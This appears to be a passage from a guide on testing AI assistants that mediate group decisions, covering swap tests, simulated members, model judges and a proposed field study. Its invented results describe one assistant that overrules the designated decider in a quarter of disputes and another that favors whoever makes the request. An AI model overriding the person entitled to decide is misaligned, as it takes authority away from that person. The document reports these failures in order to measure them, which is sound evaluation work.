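Tone needs the most care because it usually reflects how much someone cares. Someone who writes "absolutely not" probably cares more than someone who writes "I'd rather not", and an assistant should take that into account. To separate strength of preference from style, the tester can have two people say that the sea is worth 4 out of 10 to them, one politely and one rudely. GroupTravelBench can't separate them because its travelers express strong preferences firmly and weak ones mildly, so an agent that gave in to anyone who sounded firm would do well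 on it.

Three requesters, six speaking orders, two lengths and two tones make 72 versions of one dispute, before any repeats. Changing one detail at a time from a standard version, and then trying a random sample of combinations, requires fewer tests than running all 72.

An assistant can pass all of these tests and still be useless. For example, one that recommended the campsite to every family would pass because no swap would change its answer.

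### Whether members recognize themselves, and other checks

A second set of checks should therefore ask whether the output is any good for the people who share it.

To test recognition in a summary, each member reads the listed positions without names, picks out their own, rates its accuracy, and adds anything important that is missing. In the heated blankets discussion, Hanna couldn't confidently find her position in "some questions about the controller came up". Measuring each side's share of the text would miss this problem. Someone who hasn't read the thread should also answer a few questions from the summary alone, such as "Has the team set a date?" If they answer yes when no date has been set, the summary has misled them, even if all five members recognize their positions in it.

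To test whether an assistant asks useful questions, the tester saves the conversation just before a question and continues it once for each plausible answer. If every answer leads to the same plan, the question wasted someone's time. If the father's answer could have moved the family from the cottage to the campsite, the question may have been worthwhile even though he happened to say the cottage was fine. To find questions the assistant should have asked, the tester tells it one hidden preference without its having to ask. If the improvement in the plan outweighs the burden of asking, the assistant missed a useful question.

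The tests should check whether the assistant respects the authority of whoever gets to decide. Some disputes should include a record of who decides in each area, such as a manager who controls the budget and an engineer who controls the design. The assistant fails if it overrules the engineer on the design or lets the manager settle the design because she controls the money. Other disputes should have no decider, to test whether the assistant invents one. In both kinds, the person making the request should sometimes be the one with the least authority.

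### Reading a set of results

Here are invented results for three assistants, each tested on 200 disputes. Members' scores run from 0 to 10.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan changes when the same person asks again | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Plan changes when a different member asks | 46% | 3% | 15% |
| Requester's advantage, in points | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Members who recognize their own position | 88% | 52% | 91% |
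| Questions per member | 0.4 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Questions that could have changed the plan | 71% | (none asked) | 34% |
| Decider respected | 93% | 94% | 74% |
| Average score per member | 6.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Average score of the worst-off member | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

Assistant A favors whoever asks. Its plan changes far more often when a different person asks than when the same request is repeated, and the requester gains 1.8 points. This favoritism could be acceptable in a private drafting tool but not in a group chat.

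Assistant B has no requester's advantage, so a developer who ran only the swap test would choose it. But it asks no questions, half the members don't recognize their own position in what it writes, and its average score is the lowest of the three. It probably writes the same bland compromise for everyone.

Assistant C gives members the best results, including the worst-off. The difference between 12% and 15% in its first two rows is small enough to be chance. But its questions are a nuisance, and about two-thirds of them couldn't have changed anything. It also overrules the decider in a quarter of the disputes, perhaps because it tries to please everyone even when one person has the right to choose. A family might accept it with a limit on questions. A company that has delegated its budget shouldn't use it until the developer stops it from overruling the decider.

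Combining the rows into one overall score would hide all of this. A developer can instead set a minimum for each measure that matters in the product and compare only the assistants that meet every minimum.

### Simulated members

Most of these tests need simulated members, because no family will discuss the same holiday 72 times. Simulators make repetition cheap, but their behavior affects the results. Yang and colleagues reran the meetings with GPT-4o mini playing the participants instead of DeepSeek-V3. These are the success rates when everyone stated their availability at the start:

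| | DeepSeek-V3 plays the participants | GPT-4o mini plays the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 69% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 57% |

Changing the simulator reversed the order of the three models, although the original differences were small. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the weaker simulator, which followed its negotiating instructions less reliably. Developers should therefore use at least two simulators and distrust any ranking that holds for only one.

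Two good simulators can still share the same faults. GroupTravelBench's simulated travelers have definite preferences and repeat the names of attractions word for word. The program fixes in advance whether they are willing to compromise, so a tactful request may do no better than a clumsy one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such travelers may be more consistent and cooperative than people. Real relatives may also remember who chose last year's holiday, or give in and resent it.

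Simulators are most reliable in swap tests, because both versions use the same simulated people and many of the simulation's errors cancel out. They are least reliable for predicting whether a group will be satisfied.

### Model judges

Judges work best on narrow questions that the text can answer, such as "Does the summary mention the two overheated controllers?" Asking "Is this plan fair?" is much riskier, because the judge has to decide whose loss matters most, and the developer may never learn how it decided.

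Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with three people on 100 conversations. The judge's ratings differed from a person's by an average of 0.77 on a five-point scale, while people's ratings differed from the median human rating by 0.62. That median includes each person's own rating, which slightly favors the people in this comparison. The average difference also doesn't show whether the judge consistently rates particular models too highly. Cheng and colleagues had a second judge check the first one's reasoning, and it gave full marks 98% of the time. But both judges were the same model, so the second could easily miss the first one's mistakes.

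A judge's ratings may not predict what a group achieves, even if they agree well with people's ratings. Liu and colleagues calibrated their judge until its agreement with human annotators reached 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge rated their learned facilitator's moves better than those of expert-prompted facilitators 61% of the time, counting ties as half. In live conversations, the learned facilitator reduced friction, but members rated their groups only about as productive as those with the expert-prompted facilitators. Because the judge rated single moves, its ratings were better evidence of how courteous a facilitator was than of how well it helped a group make decisions.

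Developers can also run a swap test on the judge. They show it the same plan twice, once saying that the mother asked for it and once saying that the father did. If the score changes, the judge is favoring one parent, which is the bias it is supposed to detect.

### A study with real groups

Liu and colleagues' study is a useful model because 154 groups of three used the facilitator live, and every member filled in a questionnaire after each conversation. The researchers looked at both the average ratings and how much ratings differed within each group. The differences were smaller with the learned facilitator, which may mean it treated people more evenly. But small differences can also mean that everyone is equally dissatisfied, so a study should report the lowest rating too.

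That study compared groups recruited at different times, and participants didn't have to live with a shared plan afterward. A stronger design would recruit 200 households and work teams of three to six people, each with four real decisions to make over two months. Half would get an ordinary assistant, and half would get one that follows the decider, asks useful questions and names the wishes it didn't meet. The researchers would assign the two versions at random among groups of the same size, and nobody would learn which version their group had.

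The researchers would also run a swap test with real people by choosing at random who makes each request. A family can't plan the same holiday twice, but across hundreds of decisions the researchers can compare people's satisfaction when they made the request with their satisfaction when someone else did.

Before each request, every member would privately score the main options. The study would then measure three things:

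- **Satisfaction.** Members rate the plan from 1 to 7 when they first see it and again a month later, after they have lived with it. People whom the plan affects but who gave no instructions, such as the grandfather with the cat, answer the second time.
- **Later changes to the plan.** The researchers record who changed it and why, and separate a storm from a member who never wanted to go. They also ask whether anyone wanted a change but didn't propose it. Otherwise, a plan that nobody dared to question would look like a success.
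- **The worst-off member.** The main result is the lowest rating in each group after a month, averaged over groups.

The lowest of several ratings is partly due to chance, because it tends to come from whoever happened to have a bad week. Researchers should therefore also follow the member whose scores were furthest from everyone else's before the assistant replied. They can also check whether the same member repeatedly comes last. If a group of four makes four decisions, chance alone would put the same member last every time in only one group in 64.

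Members of a group share a plan, so their ratings aren't independent, and the analysis should treat each group as a single unit. If each group's lowest rating varies between groups with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study with 100 groups per assistant would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 points. A study of that size would be too small to detect rare but serious harms, such as an assistant revealing a member's pregnancy. A person should approve any nonrefundable payment during the study, and members need a private way to report harm or withdraw.

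Another 100 groups could make the same kinds of decision without an assistant. If their outnumbered members end up just as satisfied as those in the groups using the better assistant, that assistant may save people time, but it hasn't made their decisions fairer.
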